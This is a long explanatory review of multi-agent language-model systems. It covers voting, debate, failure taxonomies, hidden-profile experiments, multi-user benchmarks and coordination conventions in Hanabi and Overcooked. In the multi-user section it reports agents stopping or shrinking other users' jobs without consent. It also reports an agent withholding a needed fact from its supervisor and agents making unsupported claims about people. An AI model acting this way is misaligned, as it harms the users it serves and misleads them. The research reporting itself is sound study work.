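Suppose five agents answer a yes-or-no question independently, and each is right 70% of the time. The majority is right when at least three of them are:

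10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² + 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 + 0.7⁵ = 83.7%

Suppose five agents work in a chain, each does its step correctly 90% of the time, and none repairs an earlier error. The chain succeeds in 0.9⁵ = 59.0% of cases, so five good agents in a chain do worse than five mediocre voters. With nine agents, the vote is right 90% of the time, while the chain succeeds only 39% of the time.

Voting lowers accuracy on questions that most agents get wrong. If each of the five voters is right 40% of the time, the majority is right only 32% of the time. An average accuracy of 70% can hide such questions, because agents may be almost always right on easy questions and usually wrong on hard ones.

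A single agent's chance of getting five steps right is also the product of its chances at each step. But it still has its earlier reasoning in its context, while an agent in a chain may receive a result with no sign of how doubtful it was. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a forecasting pipeline where this happened. The later agents did not check whether the evidence they received had any substance, and the team committed to a confident probability.

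One remedy, used in *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026), is to have several agents repeat each step and vote, looking for a consensus before the work moves on. With three independent agents per step in the example above, each step succeeds 97.2% of the time and the whole chain 87%, but this takes three times as many calls to the model.

A checker could achieve the same success rate with fewer calls. If it catches 80% of errors, never rejects correct work and sends each error it catches back for one more attempt, each step again succeeds 97.2% of the time but needs only about two calls, including the check. This works only if the checker notices errors that the first agent missed, which is doubtful when both are the same model.

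### Why copies of one model are weak voters

Copies of one model tend to fail on the same questions. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026) expresses the damage as an effective number of votes:

N_eff = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

N is the number of attempts and ρ is the average correlation between the errors of two attempts, which is 0 if they are independent and 1 if they always coincide. At ρ = 0.3, eight attempts count as only about 2.6 independent votes, and even an unlimited number would count as only 1/ρ, or about 3.3.

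N_eff describes how much the share of correct votes varies, so it doesn't directly give the majority's accuracy. If the five voters above all give the same answer 30% of the time, as in the simple version of Anchan and Sen's model, the majority is right 79.6% of the time instead of 83.7%.

*Model Capability Dominates* examined and rejected the idea of giving each voter a different strategy for competition mathematics, such as working backwards or trying small cases first. Using different models may also help less than expected. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors coincide more between models that share a developer or base architecture, and also between models that are individually accurate. A team of the best available models could therefore have fewer independent errors to cancel than a team of weaker ones.

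*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on legal questions. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4%. The paper attributes the vote's lower accuracy to shared errors, but an equal vote also lets weak models outvote the best one. To use the best model alone, a user would have to know in advance which one it was.

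Agents that share a model can make the same choices even when there is no right answer. In one Anthropic experiment, agents wrote short stories without a set subject, and several, in more than one run, chose the title "The Cartographer's Last Commission". In another, Anthropic asked a group of agents to each create something impressive. Over half built compilers or programs that simulate light, and those with similar projects ran into similar failures.

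### When discussion lowers accuracy

Agents that discuss their answers can correct each other, but they can also talk each other out of correct answers. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi works out when the second effect is larger. Let p be the share of agents that are right before a round of discussion, a the probability that a wrong agent becomes right during the round, and b the probability that a right agent becomes wrong. After the round, the expected share of right agents is

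p′ = p(1 − b) + (1 − p)a

The change is therefore

p′ − p = a(1 − p) − bp = a − (a + b)p

This is positive as long as p is below the threshold

p* = a / (a + b)

If a is 0.3 and b is 0.1, the threshold is 75%. Discussion helps agents that start below 75% accuracy and hurts those that start above it:

| Accuracy at the start | After 1 round | After 2 rounds | After 3 rounds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
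| 50% | 60% | 66% | 70% |
| 75% | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 90% | 84% | 80% | 78% |

Discussion can lower a team's accuracy even though it is three times as likely to correct a wrong agent as to mislead a right one. At 90% accuracy, there are nine right agents for every wrong one, so discussion misleads more agents than it corrects.

The model assumes that a and b stay the same however many of an agent's peers are right. In a real discussion, an agent with the right answer is probably less likely to change it when most of its peers agree. That would make a correct majority safer than the formula predicts, and a correct minority more vulnerable. In another of the forecasting cases in *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, mutual criticism eliminated a correct minority view.

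Counting how often agents change their answers doesn't show that they persuaded each other. If agents ignored every message and answered again, with a 70% chance of being right each time, wrong agents would become right 70% of the time and right agents would become wrong 30% of the time. This would give a threshold of 70% without any persuasion. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi therefore recommends comparing agents that discuss their answers with agents that answer again without communicating.

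The threshold also concerns the average agent's accuracy, whereas a team is usually judged on its joint answer. Five independent agents that are each right 60% of the time produce a correct majority in 68% of cases. With the probabilities above, one round of discussion raises the average agent's accuracy to 66%. If the agents all agree afterwards, the majority is also right 66% of the time, so discussion makes the team slightly less accurate even though it improves the average agent.

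Agreement also makes errors harder to notice. In Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's experiment, five copies of Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, debated 250 exam questions for three rounds. They unanimously chose a wrong answer on 16.4% of the questions, compared with 2.4% for five independent answers. A user who relied on disagreement to detect errors would therefore have had no warning of about seven times as many wrong answers after the debate.

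An outside check can raise the threshold. Suppose a program tests each proposed change of answer and accepts 90% of the corrections but only 10% of the changes for the worse. Then a falls to 0.27 and b to 0.01, so the threshold rises from 75% to 96%. A test of whether discussion itself contributes anything would need to give a single agent access to the same program.

### Fourteen ways to fail

These calculations leave out many ordinary faults, such as an agent stopping too early. Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, collected the complete records, or *traces*, of teams working on programming, mathematics and general tasks. The teams came from seven software frameworks and ran on models such as GPT-4 and Claude 3.

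Human experts studied 150 traces and listed the types of failure they found. Annotators who applied the list separately reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. A language model then used the list to label the full collection of 1,642 traces, and its agreement with the human labels was 0.77. The shares below are percentages of all the failures found, and one trace can contain several.

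| Category | Failure | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| System design (44.2%) | Repeating a finished step | 15.7% |
| | Not knowing when to stop | 12.4% |
| | Violating the task's requirements | 11.8% |
| | Losing the conversation history | 2.8% |
| | Stepping outside the assigned role | 1.5% |
| Misalignment between agents (32.3%) | Acting differently from one's own reasoning | 13.2% |
| | Drifting away from the task | 7.4% |
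| | Not asking for clarification | 6.8% |
| | Restarting the conversation | 2.2% |
| | Ignoring another agent's input | 1.9% |
| | Withholding information | 0.85% |
| Checking the result (23.5%) | Checking incorrectly | 9.1% |
| | Checking incompletely or not at all | 8.2% |
| | Ending too early | 6.2% |

Most of these failures don't require a team. A single agent can also repeat a step, misread the task or do something other than what it just decided to do. Only two kinds of failure, ignoring a teammate and withholding information from one, clearly require a second agent, and together they account for less than 3% of the failures. They could still matter if they are especially damaging, which the counts don't measure. In one trace, an agent knew that a login required a phone number as the username but didn't tell the agent supervising it, and the login kept failing.

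Cemri and colleagues also tried to improve two of the teams without changing the underlying model. One was ChatDev, which imitates a software company, with agents in roles such as chief executive and programmer. Clearer role instructions raised its success rate on small programming projects from 25.0% to 34.4%. A different change made the agents keep revising until the chief technology officer agent confirmed that they had addressed every review comment, and the success rate reached 40.6%. These percentages are consistent with 8, 11 and 13 successes in 32 projects, so the sizes of the gains are uncertain. On HumanEval, which has easier programming tasks, the same changes raised the score only from 89.6% to 91.5%.

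The other team solved mathematics problems using the AG2 framework. With GPT-4, a clearer prompt that included a checking step raised accuracy from 84.8% to 89.8%, while splitting the work between a solver, a coder and a verifier gave 85.5%. With GPT-4o, both changes gave about 89%. The results suggest that improving the prompt can sometimes help as much as changing the team's structure, but there was no single agent for comparison, so they don't show whether either team was worth using.

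Cemri and colleagues conclude that better models alone will not remove all these failures, because a badly organised group of capable people can fail too. Some failures, however, do look like weaknesses of older models. *MASLab* (2025) examined a team in the AgentVerse framework that ran on a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. On two of three tests, more than half of the team's failures happened because the model did not write its output in the required format, for instance when it had to list the agents to recruit. A stronger model would probably make fewer formatting mistakes.

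The mix of failures also depends on how the agents are connected. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) examines agents that hold private information and work for different people. It finds no counterpart to repeated steps, lost history or restarted conversations, which together make up a fifth of the failures in Cemri's collection, but it does find failures that can arise only when information is private or people's interests differ.

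### When each agent knows something different

Agents can fail to use private information, even though it should be their best reason to communicate. Suppose four agents must choose between two job candidates, A and B. All four know the same three points in favour of A, and each also knows one point in favour of B that the others don't. If all the points matter equally, each agent sees A leading by three to one, although B leads by four to three overall. Psychologists call this a *hidden profile*, and human groups often choose the wrong option because they mostly discuss what everyone already knows.

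In August 2026, Anthropic reported an experiment in which groups of four Claude agents discussed and voted on decisions like this about hiring, investments and property, in 400 episodes per model. Groups running Claude Mythos 5 chose the better option about 85% of the time, while those running the other models did so 17% to 36% of the time. The other models did worse than the 50% expected from guessing because the shared facts pointed to the wrong option. A single agent with all the facts was right in nearly every episode.

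The single agent succeeded, so the models could weigh the facts correctly once they had them. The groups must therefore have lost accuracy because they didn't share decisive facts or didn't give them enough weight. But the single agent is in effect a central controller, which a designer can't always build.

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi examined both problems more closely by splitting evidence among five agents, though with the same small Llama model. Each agent saw four shared facts that favoured a wrong answer and two of six private facts that favoured the right one. All five agents mentioned all of their private facts in only 6% of cases. When all five had chosen the wrong answer, an agent abandoned it only 4.4% of the time. This rose to 63% when the researcher replaced the peers' messages with messages about a different question. Agreement among the peers apparently kept agents from reconsidering.

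Telling agents to take lone dissenters more seriously could make them easier to deceive. Anthropic tested this risk separately by giving an agent reports from four scripted scouts, one of which sometimes lied. The reports overlapped, so the agent could in principle identify the liar from contradictions. As the scout lied more often, Sonnet models' accuracy in choosing routes fell to about 62%, while Mythos 5's stayed near 85%. Mythos 5 did well at both trusting a lone source and resisting a dishonest one, so better judgement can improve both.

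### One agent per user

The agents in the hidden-profile experiment had the same goal, whereas Paliskara and colleagues studied agents whose users shared a resource but wanted different things. Some of the difficulties in the latter study therefore come from conflicting interests and may not affect specialists working on one task.

The study behind the MAMUBench benchmark compared one agent serving all the users with separate agents for each user, in 77 scenarios across four environments. The benchmark contains 74 of these scenarios, from three of the environments. In the first environment, researchers share a computing budget too small for all their jobs. In the second, programmers want their changes merged before a deadline. In the third, urgent patients need appointments at a fully booked clinic, so someone with a routine appointment has to move. In the fourth, people arrange a group meal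 or trip, and one of them has a special request, such as ordering only a side dish.

The table gives the results for Claude Opus 5 first and Claude Sonnet 5 second. The separate agents could send each other messages.

| Shared resource | Agents | Measure | One agent for everyone | One agent per user |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Computing budget | 4 to 16 | Value of finished jobs, relative to the best possible | 64% / 32% | 30% / 12% |
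| Merge queue | 4 | Value of merged changes, relative to the best possible | 92% / 93% | 81% / 78% |
| Clinic calendar | 17 to 52 | Urgent patient seen in time and displaced patient rebooked | 84.3% / 74.2% | 70.5% / 65.3% |
| Group order or booking | 4 to 16 | Special request honoured | About twice as often | – |

A run of every MAMUBench scenario with communicating Opus 5 agents used about 3.4 billion tokens, out of about 5.4 billion for all arrangements combined, so a lack of tokens does not explain why the separate agents did worse.

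Without messages, the agents sharing a computing budget achieved only 7% and 2% of the possible value. But at the clinic, Opus 5 agents that could not message each other succeeded more often than those that could, at 81.0% compared with 69.5% on the episodes that both completed. The agents without messages could still read shared patient notes and the calendar, so they could coordinate that way.

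### What went wrong, and what helped

In the computing budget task, many agents took no action. In groups of 4, 66% of Sonnet 5 agents and 82% of GPT-5.6 Sol agents acted, but in groups of 16 only 10% and 25% did. The larger groups also had different scenarios, so size may not explain the whole drop. GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times per episode, while Opus 5 agents never did. Episodes with such interference usually scored higher, so a good group score doesn't show that every user was treated well.

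Adding a leader with no jobs of its own improved results for every group size. When Paliskara and colleagues also told the leader to rank jobs by value, groups of 4 and 8 did better than the single agent serving everyone, but groups of 16 did not. In the merge queue, a leader wasn't necessary. Opus 5 agents did about as well without one when each knew the release manager's order of priority, while Sonnet 5 agents also needed an instruction to drop the last change. With both a leader and these instructions, the groups reached 97% of the possible value.

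When a patient's details reached the clinic over several calls, Opus 5 agents failed to book some urgent patients in time. Missing information explained only part of this, since in 80% of those cases some agent had all the relevant facts by the end. The Opus 5 agents often booked a later day to avoid moving a routine appointment, while Sonnet 5 agents more often suggested a waiting list, self-care or the emergency department.

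The most effective instructions told the agents to insist on a same-day appointment, to act on facts from another caller, and to finish the booking before ending the call. Success rose to 95.3% for Opus 5 and 91.8% for Sonnet 5, well above the single agent in the table. However, that agent had only its original instructions, and the new ones might have helped it too. The result shows that the groups' failures were fixable, but not that a well-instructed group outperforms a well-instructed single agent.

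In the group orders, having a leader made almost no difference because the main problem was timing. The agent that placed the order had been sent the special request in at least 94% of completed episodes, but the request was in its context before it ordered in only 47% to 67%. The agent honoured the request 56% to 68% of the time when it arrived in context before the order, and 19% to 36% otherwise. This fault could affect any team whose members act while messages are still waiting to be read, even if the team has a single goal.

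Paliskara and colleagues reran failed episodes. Without any changes, the reruns honoured the request in 45.5% of cases for Opus 5 and 30.3% for Sonnet 5, which shows how much chance was involved. When only a leader could place the order, the rates were 47.4% and 29.4%. When software blocked the order until the agent had read its messages, they were 73.1% and 62.3%.

Reading the messages did not prevent every mistake. In 65% to 77% of the original group episodes, depending on the model, an agent made at least one change that went against the special request. Claude agents also made unsupported claims about people in more than half of their episodes, according to Claude Opus 5, which judged transcripts from both its own agents and Sonnet 5's. Paliskara and colleagues did not check those judgements against human ones or establish that either behaviour caused the lower success rate.

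## Why a practised team can adapt badly to change

Agents that train together adapt to each other's behaviour, and part of their score depends on that behaviour staying the same. When a partner, the task or the team size changes, a practised team can do worse than agents that never relied on such consistency.

### Two equally good agreements

Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2025), in *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs*, describe a one-step game for two agents that works like the climbing game, with these shared rewards:

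| | Action 1 | Action 2 | Action 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Action 1 | 2 | −2 | 1 |
| Action 2 | −2 | 2 | 1 |
| Action 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Two agents that learn together can earn 2 by both choosing action 1 or both choosing action 2. The two options are equally good, so chance decides which one a pair settles on. If an agent that learned to choose action 1 is then paired with one that learned to choose action 2, they earn −2. When both habits are equally common, agents with random partners average 0. Action 3 never earns more than 1, but it works with any partner.

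An agreement like this is a *private convention*, a signal or habit that works only with partners that have also learned it. Researchers detect private conventions by comparing an agent's score with its training partner (*self-play*) to its score with agents from separate training runs (*cross-play*). Here the gap is 2 points.

### Hanabi and Overcooked

In the card game Hanabi, players can't see their own cards, so they give each other hints about colours and numbers. In *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020) trained 12 agents with one of the best methods of the time. The agents averaged 23.97 points out of 25 with the partners they had trained with (self-play), but 2.52 with partners trained separately (cross-play). One agent used a particular colour hint to mean "discard your first card", while its new partner took it to mean "play your second card".

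Hu and colleagues also paired a self-play agent with 20 members of a board game club, and the pairs averaged 9.15 points. The same agent had scored 20.99 in cross-play with agents that differed from it only in their random starting values. A high cross-play score within one method therefore does not guarantee that an agent will play well with people.

Carroll, Shah and colleagues paired agents with 60 people in the game Overcooked for *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (2019). In a kitchen with two pots, the self-play agents used only one and waited beside it while their human partners filled the other. In a ring-shaped kitchen, they acted as if everyone would walk in the same direction and kept colliding with people until the people gave way. Agents that had trained with a model of human play scored significantly higher.

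Not all such failures come from conflicting conventions. Gessler and colleagues collected situations from games between separately trained agents and used them as starting points for further self-play. The agents still never trained with a stranger, so they had no chance to agree on a convention, but their cross-play scores rose sharply in three of the five original kitchens:

| Kitchen | Self-play | Cross-play | Cross-play after varied starts |
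| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cramped Room | 259 | 257 | 255 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 278 | 278 | 276 |
| Coordination Ring | 214 | 96 | 198 |
| Forced Coordination | 199 | 138 | 193 |
| Counter Circuit | 163 | 59 | 140 |

So most of the gap in these kitchens came from unfamiliar situations. An agent that knows how to make soup can still get stuck because its partner has put a plate on an unusual counter. Varied starting points helped much less in the newer OvercookedV2 kitchens, which test conventions better because cooks also have to interpret each other's behaviour.

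### Training with varied partners

One remedy is to train an agent with many different partners. Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, call their version *fictitious co-play*:

1. Train 32 agents separately, each in self-play.
2. Save a copy of each at the start of training, at the point where it earns half its final reward, and at the end. This gives 96 partners with different habits and levels of skill.
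3. Stop these partners from learning, and train a new agent with partners drawn from the pool.

Since the partners no longer change, the new agent has to adapt to them. The agent and a program that imitates human cooks together delivered 10.6 soups per game, compared with 4.7 when the pool contained only fully trained partners. In a study with 114 people, the agent also scored significantly higher than self-play agents.

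The pool contains only behaviour that training happens to produce. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes a kitchen where tomato soup takes more moves than onion soup, so every partner in the pool makes onion soup. The agent trained with this pool ruined the soup of a person who wanted to cook tomatoes.

CoMeDi, a method from *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023), trains partners to use different conventions. In one kitchen, people averaged 3.68 points with a CoMeDi agent, 2.08 with a self-play agent and 3.25 with an expert human partner.

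### Other-play

*Other-play*, the method that Hu and colleagues introduced, prevents agents from relying on arbitrary labels. It uses the game's *symmetries*, which are ways of swapping labels that leave the game unchanged. In the game above, swapping actions 1 and 2 is a symmetry. Training works like this:

1. The designer lists the symmetries.
2. At the start of each game, the algorithm picks a symmetry at random for each agent and relabels what that agent sees and does.
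3. The agents learn as usual from the shared reward.

Two agents that always choose "action 1" now clash in half of their games and earn an average reward of 0, while action 3 still earns 1. The agents therefore learn to choose action 3, which earns half of the best possible reward but works with unfamiliar partners.

In Hanabi, other-play lowered the self-play score much less. The five colours are interchangeable, so there are 120 ways to relabel them. Other-play raised the average cross-play score from 2.52 to 15.32, while self-play fell only from 23.97 to 23.93. With an extra training task, predicting which cards are playable, cross-play reached 22.07. The board game players averaged 15.75 points with an other-play agent and 9.15 with the self-play agent. The self-play score probably fell so little because Hanabi has many good conventions that don't depend on a particular colour.

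Relabelling doesn't remove every private convention. For example, one agent used a hint of any colour to mean "play your fifth card", which works the same way however the colours are relabelled. The designer also has to know the symmetries in advance, although *Expected Return Symmetries* (2025) reports better cross-play with symmetries that an algorithm learned.

Other-play does seem robust to differences in programming. In *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026) trained agents with 11 variants of the code for Yokai, another cooperative card game. Agents from different variants averaged 4.85 points together, compared with 4.89 for agents from the same variant.

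Forkel and colleagues found a simpler method that doesn't need a list of symmetries. During training, they gave agents a large bonus for acting unpredictably, which discouraged them from settling early on an arbitrary choice. After training, the agents took their most likely action. This nearly closed the gap in Hanabi, but in Yokai a bonus large enough to make all training runs agree produced very poor play.

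### Learning a stranger's habits during play

An agent can also work out its partner's conventions while they play, which is known as *ad hoc teamwork*. Suppose the three-action game lasts ten rounds and a newcomer's partner always follows one of the two agreements. The newcomer can choose action 3 in the first round, see what its partner does and match it from then on. It earns 1 + 9 × 2 = 19, compared with 20 for a practised pair and 10 for agents that always choose action 3.

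Adapting is harder when both agents are trying to do it. If both begin with action 3, neither learns anything about the other. If each chooses action 1 or 2 at random until they match, they clash once on average and earn about 16.

In a longer game, the agent can keep a probability for each kind of partner. Suppose half of all cooks prefer to fetch onions and do so 80% of the time, while the other half do so 20% of the time. After seeing its partner fetch an onion once, the agent can be 80% sure the partner prefers onions. After seeing it twice, the agent can be 94% sure. The method fails if the partner is a kind the agent has never considered.

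People also find it hard to coordinate with unfamiliar partners. In *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* (2022), two AI agents outscored Hanabi experts who each had more than 500 hours of practice when everyone played with unfamiliar partners. When the partners were other experts, the experts clearly outscored the agents, although the number of games was small.

### What language models changed in 2026

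In *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026) gave a language model the rules of a game and up to two hours to write a program that would play well with independently written partners. The model could test its program only in self-play, and the finished program ran without the model.

The table gives average scores across the six OvercookedV2 kitchens, calculated from the results for each kitchen. Scores can be negative because the game deducts points for some actions.

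| Method | Self-play | Cross-play |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary self-play | 171 | −17 |
| Self-play with varied starts | 164 | 12 |
| Other-play | 142 | 15 |
| Fictitious co-play | 58 | 16 |
| Program by GPT-6 Astra | 179 | 170 |
| Program by Claude Fable 5.1 | 185 | 176 |

Other-play lost 17% of the self-play score and fictitious co-play lost two thirds, yet neither made agents work well with unfamiliar partners. Claude's programs lost none of the self-play score. In the two kitchens where agents have to form a convention during the game, the programs scored 172 and 218 in cross-play, compared with −3 and −11 for other-play.

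The models may have coordinated partly because they learned similar ideas from similar training text. They probably hadn't just memorised solutions, because GPT-6 Astra could not name any of the six kitchens and the programs worked in two new ones. When Chirra and colleagues told the models to maximise self-play instead, the more capable models scored higher with their own partners, but the gap between their self-play and cross-play scores was also larger. Private conventions can therefore arise outside reinforcement learning too.

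Hanabi shows how far compatibility with people can differ from compatibility between agents. Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025), in *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, built bots that imitate human players from a large collection of games. Chirra and colleagues used these bots along with one that follows a written set of human conventions:

| Agent | Self-play | Cross-play | With human-like bots | With convention bot |
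| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Independent PPO | 24.5 | 15.6 | 13.6 | 4.0 |
| Independent PPO with a large randomness bonus | 24.5 | 24.4 | 11.6 | 4.4 |
| Claude's program, without the written conventions | 20.6 | 19.5 | 19.3 | 14.9 |
| Claude's program, with them | 21.8 | 20.8 | 18.2 | 20.3 |
| Neural network guided by the program | 24.3 | 24.0 | 21.0 | 21.7 |

The randomness bonus made agents almost perfectly compatible with each other but slightly worse with human-like bots. Giving Claude the written conventions helped most with the bot that follows them. The neural network in the last row trained in self-play with an extra incentive to choose the same actions as Claude's program. It kept nearly all of its peak score and worked well with both kinds of bot.

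### A new kitchen, a missing cook or a larger team

A change in the task can make a division of labour inefficient even if the partners stay the same. In the earlier example of fixed roles, where each soup takes 12 steps for the onions and 8 for the rest, two specialists finish a soup every 12 steps. Two generalists who each take 20 steps to make a soup finish one every 10 steps on average, provided they don't have to wait for a pot or get in each other's way. If a new recipe changes the split to 4 and 16 steps, the specialists slow to one soup every 16 steps, while the generalists still average one every 10.

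Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) changed both the kitchen and the partner in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*. Agents that had trained in a single kitchen failed in 100 new ones, even if they had practised with varied partners. Training in many kitchens was not enough either if an agent's only partner was a copy of itself. In a simpler task, two agents had to meet at the same goal. When both the goals and the partner were new, an agent trained this way earned about half as much reward as one that had also trained with varied partners.

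The agent with both kinds of practice also scored highest in tests with 73 human players in two kitchens it had never seen, although four of the five agents it was compared with had trained in those kitchens. Varied practice did not lower its performance here. But the kitchens were new from the start of each game, so the study doesn't show how well agents adjust to a change partway through.

Losing a teammate can be worse for specialists than for generalists. If the onion cook stops working, the team delivers nothing until the other cook takes over, and a cook that has only ever handled bowls may not know how. A team of two generalists would lose about half its output if one stopped working.

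A partner that moves at random is a rough stand-in for a missing one, though it also gets in the way. With such a partner, the fictitious co-play agents of Strouse and colleagues delivered 8.6 soups per game, while agents trained only with skilled partners delivered 1.0. The study did not sort agents into specialists and generalists, so this evidence is indirect, but it suggests that an agent learns to do the whole job only if its training partners are sometimes useless. Even a generalist can't always make up for a missing partner. In the Forced Coordination kitchen, for example, neither cook can reach everything needed to deliver a soup.

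Changing the number of agents can also cause a technical problem. A network with a separate input for each teammate has no input for an additional one. CommNet avoids this by averaging the messages, which keeps the input the same size for any number of senders. But an added agent can still disrupt the coordination a team has learned, as when a third cook blocks a passage that two cooks had learned to share.

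*Towards Zero-Shot Coordination between Teams of Agents* (Abderezaei, Lin and colleagues, 2025) extended Overcooked to larger groups and tested games with two, three and five players, some of them unfamiliar to the others. Agents trained for this mix cooperated better with their own team and the unfamiliar players at the same time than self-play agents did.

### Rigid roles in language-model teams

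A language-model agent can change its role without retraining if someone rewrites its instructions, but designers often fix the roles and tools. Graham Neubig of OpenHands, which makes software for coding agents, criticised this in *Don't Sleep on Single-agent Systems*, an essay from the time of GPT-4o.

Neubig's example is CodeR, a team of agents that repairs software. A manager writes the plan, a second agent reproduces the fault, a third finds the files responsible, a fourth edits them, and a fifth, the verifier, decides whether the problem is solved. The verifier can only answer yes or no. If it needs to search the files to be sure, it has no tool to do so, although another agent does.

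The agent that finds the faulty files may also pass on only a summary that leaves out details the editor needs. Neubig adds that a team's many prompts and programs are harder to maintain, and proposes a single agent with general tools for writing code, running it and browsing the web. Neubig still recommends teams when one agent has access to privileged information or agents represent different people.

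The essay contains no measurements. Its first objection applies to narrow roles rather than to teams in general, since a designer could let the verifier search files while still giving it a separate context. However, that would not restore the details missing from a summary.

People have similar trouble when strict roles keep information from them. *TeamBench* (Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports that human teams spent more effort coordinating to share information that some roles lacked, while people working alone worked through the task directly.

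OpenHands later published a case for teams on its own blog. Geng (2026) writes in *Effective Strategies for Asynchronous Software Engineering Agents* that a single agent struggles with accuracy and time on jobs with dozens of interdependent parts, such as building a whole software library. Geng's system, CAID, has agents work on separate branches of the code, then merges and tests their changes. Agents can consult the code and test results directly, so they depend less on each other's summaries.

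### Replanning during the task

An orchestrator can also replace a plan that isn't working or create a subagent with the missing tools. The orchestrator in a system called Magentic-One makes a new plan when a web search stalls. Another system, Captain-Agent, assembles a different team for each task.

This flexibility also introduces mistakes. According to *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026), Magentic-One's failures often arise while the orchestrator is replanning, and Captain-Agent's failures are spread across choosing agents, planning, coordinating and using tools. The faults are also hard to trace. When Magentic-One's orchestrator was responsible for a failure, automatic methods identified the orchestrator as the source only 38% of the time.

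Frequent replanning doesn't help if an agent's model of its partner is wrong. Carroll and colleagues tested this in Overcooked with a planner that computed a near-optimal plan for both cooks, carried out one step, and then replanned based on what its partner had done. It did very well with a copy of itself but much worse with a program imitating a human, largely because its plans assumed that its partner would move as efficiently as possible. It improved when the researchers gave it an exact model of that partner, but got stuck in loops when the model was less accurate.

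Language-model agents can also detect a change and fail to act on it. In *Bayesian Partner Modelling enables Adaptive Replanning for LLM Coordination*, Goel, Ellendula and colleagues (2026) observe that agents often keep following an outdated plan long after a partner has visibly changed strategy in the middle of a task. Their own agent continually estimates what its partner is doing and interrupts its plan only when the partner's actions directly contradict that estimate.

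The *belief–action gap* is the percentage of decisions in which an agent judges its partner correctly but still does something that doesn't fit that judgement. If this happens in 20 of 100 decisions, the gap is 20%. Better information about the partner would not reduce the gap, because the agent already has the right information and isn't using it.

Goel and colleagues examine how an agent should adjust to a teammate, so their work doesn't show whether a team adjusts better than a single agent. To find out, researchers would need to give the same task to a team with fixed roles, a team whose orchestrator can replan, and a single agent with the same budget, then change the task partway through. They would then compare the finished work and the time and tokens each needed to recover.

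## Teams and single agents compared at equal budgets

A team is hard to compare fairly with a single agent, even when nothing changes during the task. Five agents that discuss a question for two rounds call the model ten times, while a single agent may call it once. If the team scores higher, the cause may be the discussion or just the extra calls.

### One attempt, five votes and a debate

Choi, Zhu and Li published results in *Debate or Vote* (2025) that help separate these explanations. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi gives their averages over 14 combinations of model and test:

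| Method | Accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| One agent, one attempt | 67.0% |
| Majority vote of five independent attempts | 74.7% |
| Five agents debating for two rounds | 71.5% |

Sampling, the step from one attempt to five votes, adds 7.6 percentage points to the average score. Coordination, the step from five votes to a debate, takes away 3.1, so the agents would have scored higher on average if they had just voted on their first answers. The first and last rows alone show only the net gain of 4.5 points, which a reader could mistake for the effect of debate. (These differences come from unrounded averages.)

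The five votes were the debating agents' own first answers, so the vote used fewer tokens than the debate. In eight of the 14 combinations, debate scored no higher than the vote, so the extra tokens brought no benefit. In the other six it scored higher, but a few more votes might have achieved the same. Researchers can credit coordination with a gain only if they give the single agent at least as many tokens as the team.

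### The price of a debate

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi converts the cost of a debate into a number of independent attempts, or *samples*:

k = KT + (T − 1)K(K − 1)r

K is the number of agents, T is the number of rounds, and r is the answer's share of all the tokens in one sample, including the prompt. The first term counts calls to the model. The second adds the tokens that agents use to read each other's answers, since each agent reads K − 1 answers in every round after the first.

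If the prompt and the answer have 500 tokens each, r is 0.5 and a sample uses 1,000 tokens. Five agents debating for two rounds make ten calls, which use 10,000 tokens. In the second round, each agent also reads four answers of 500 tokens, which adds another 10,000. The debate therefore uses as many tokens as 20 samples, four times as many as a vote among five samples. A third round raises the total to the equivalent of 35 samples, or about 53 if every agent rereads the whole discussion each time.

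The formula prices reading and writing equally, but providers usually charge less for reading. If reading cost a fifth as much as writing, the two-round debate would cost as much as about 13 samples. Sampling is also faster because all the samples can run at once, while the second round of a debate has to wait for the first.

Majority voting works only when answers can match. For an essay or a long program, Sajjadi Mohammadabadi recommends comparing the team with independent attempts followed by one call that reads them all and selects or combines the best.

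### Nine studies with stronger baselines

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi collected results for 516 team configurations from nine studies and sorted the comparisons by what the single agent had been allowed to do:

| Single-agent baseline | Comparisons | Team's average difference |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One attempt | 358 | −3.2 points |
| Several attempts | 360 | −5.1 points |
| Same limit as the team on some resource | 114 | −1.2 points |

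In 318 cases, the same team could be compared with a single agent given one attempt and with a single agent given several. Teams beat one attempt in 123 of these cases, but 53 of those wins disappeared against several attempts. Only 15 of the 53 had been clearly distinguishable from chance, so many were doubtful even against one attempt.

Surprisingly, teams did worse on average than even one attempt, but a single study supplied 180 of the 358 comparisons in the first row. Weighting each study equally shrinks the average deficit to about 1 point.

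Of the 516 configurations, 356 did no better than a baseline that used the same amount of the measured resource or less. Another 51 beat a baseline that used the same amount or more, and the remaining 109 results were undecided.

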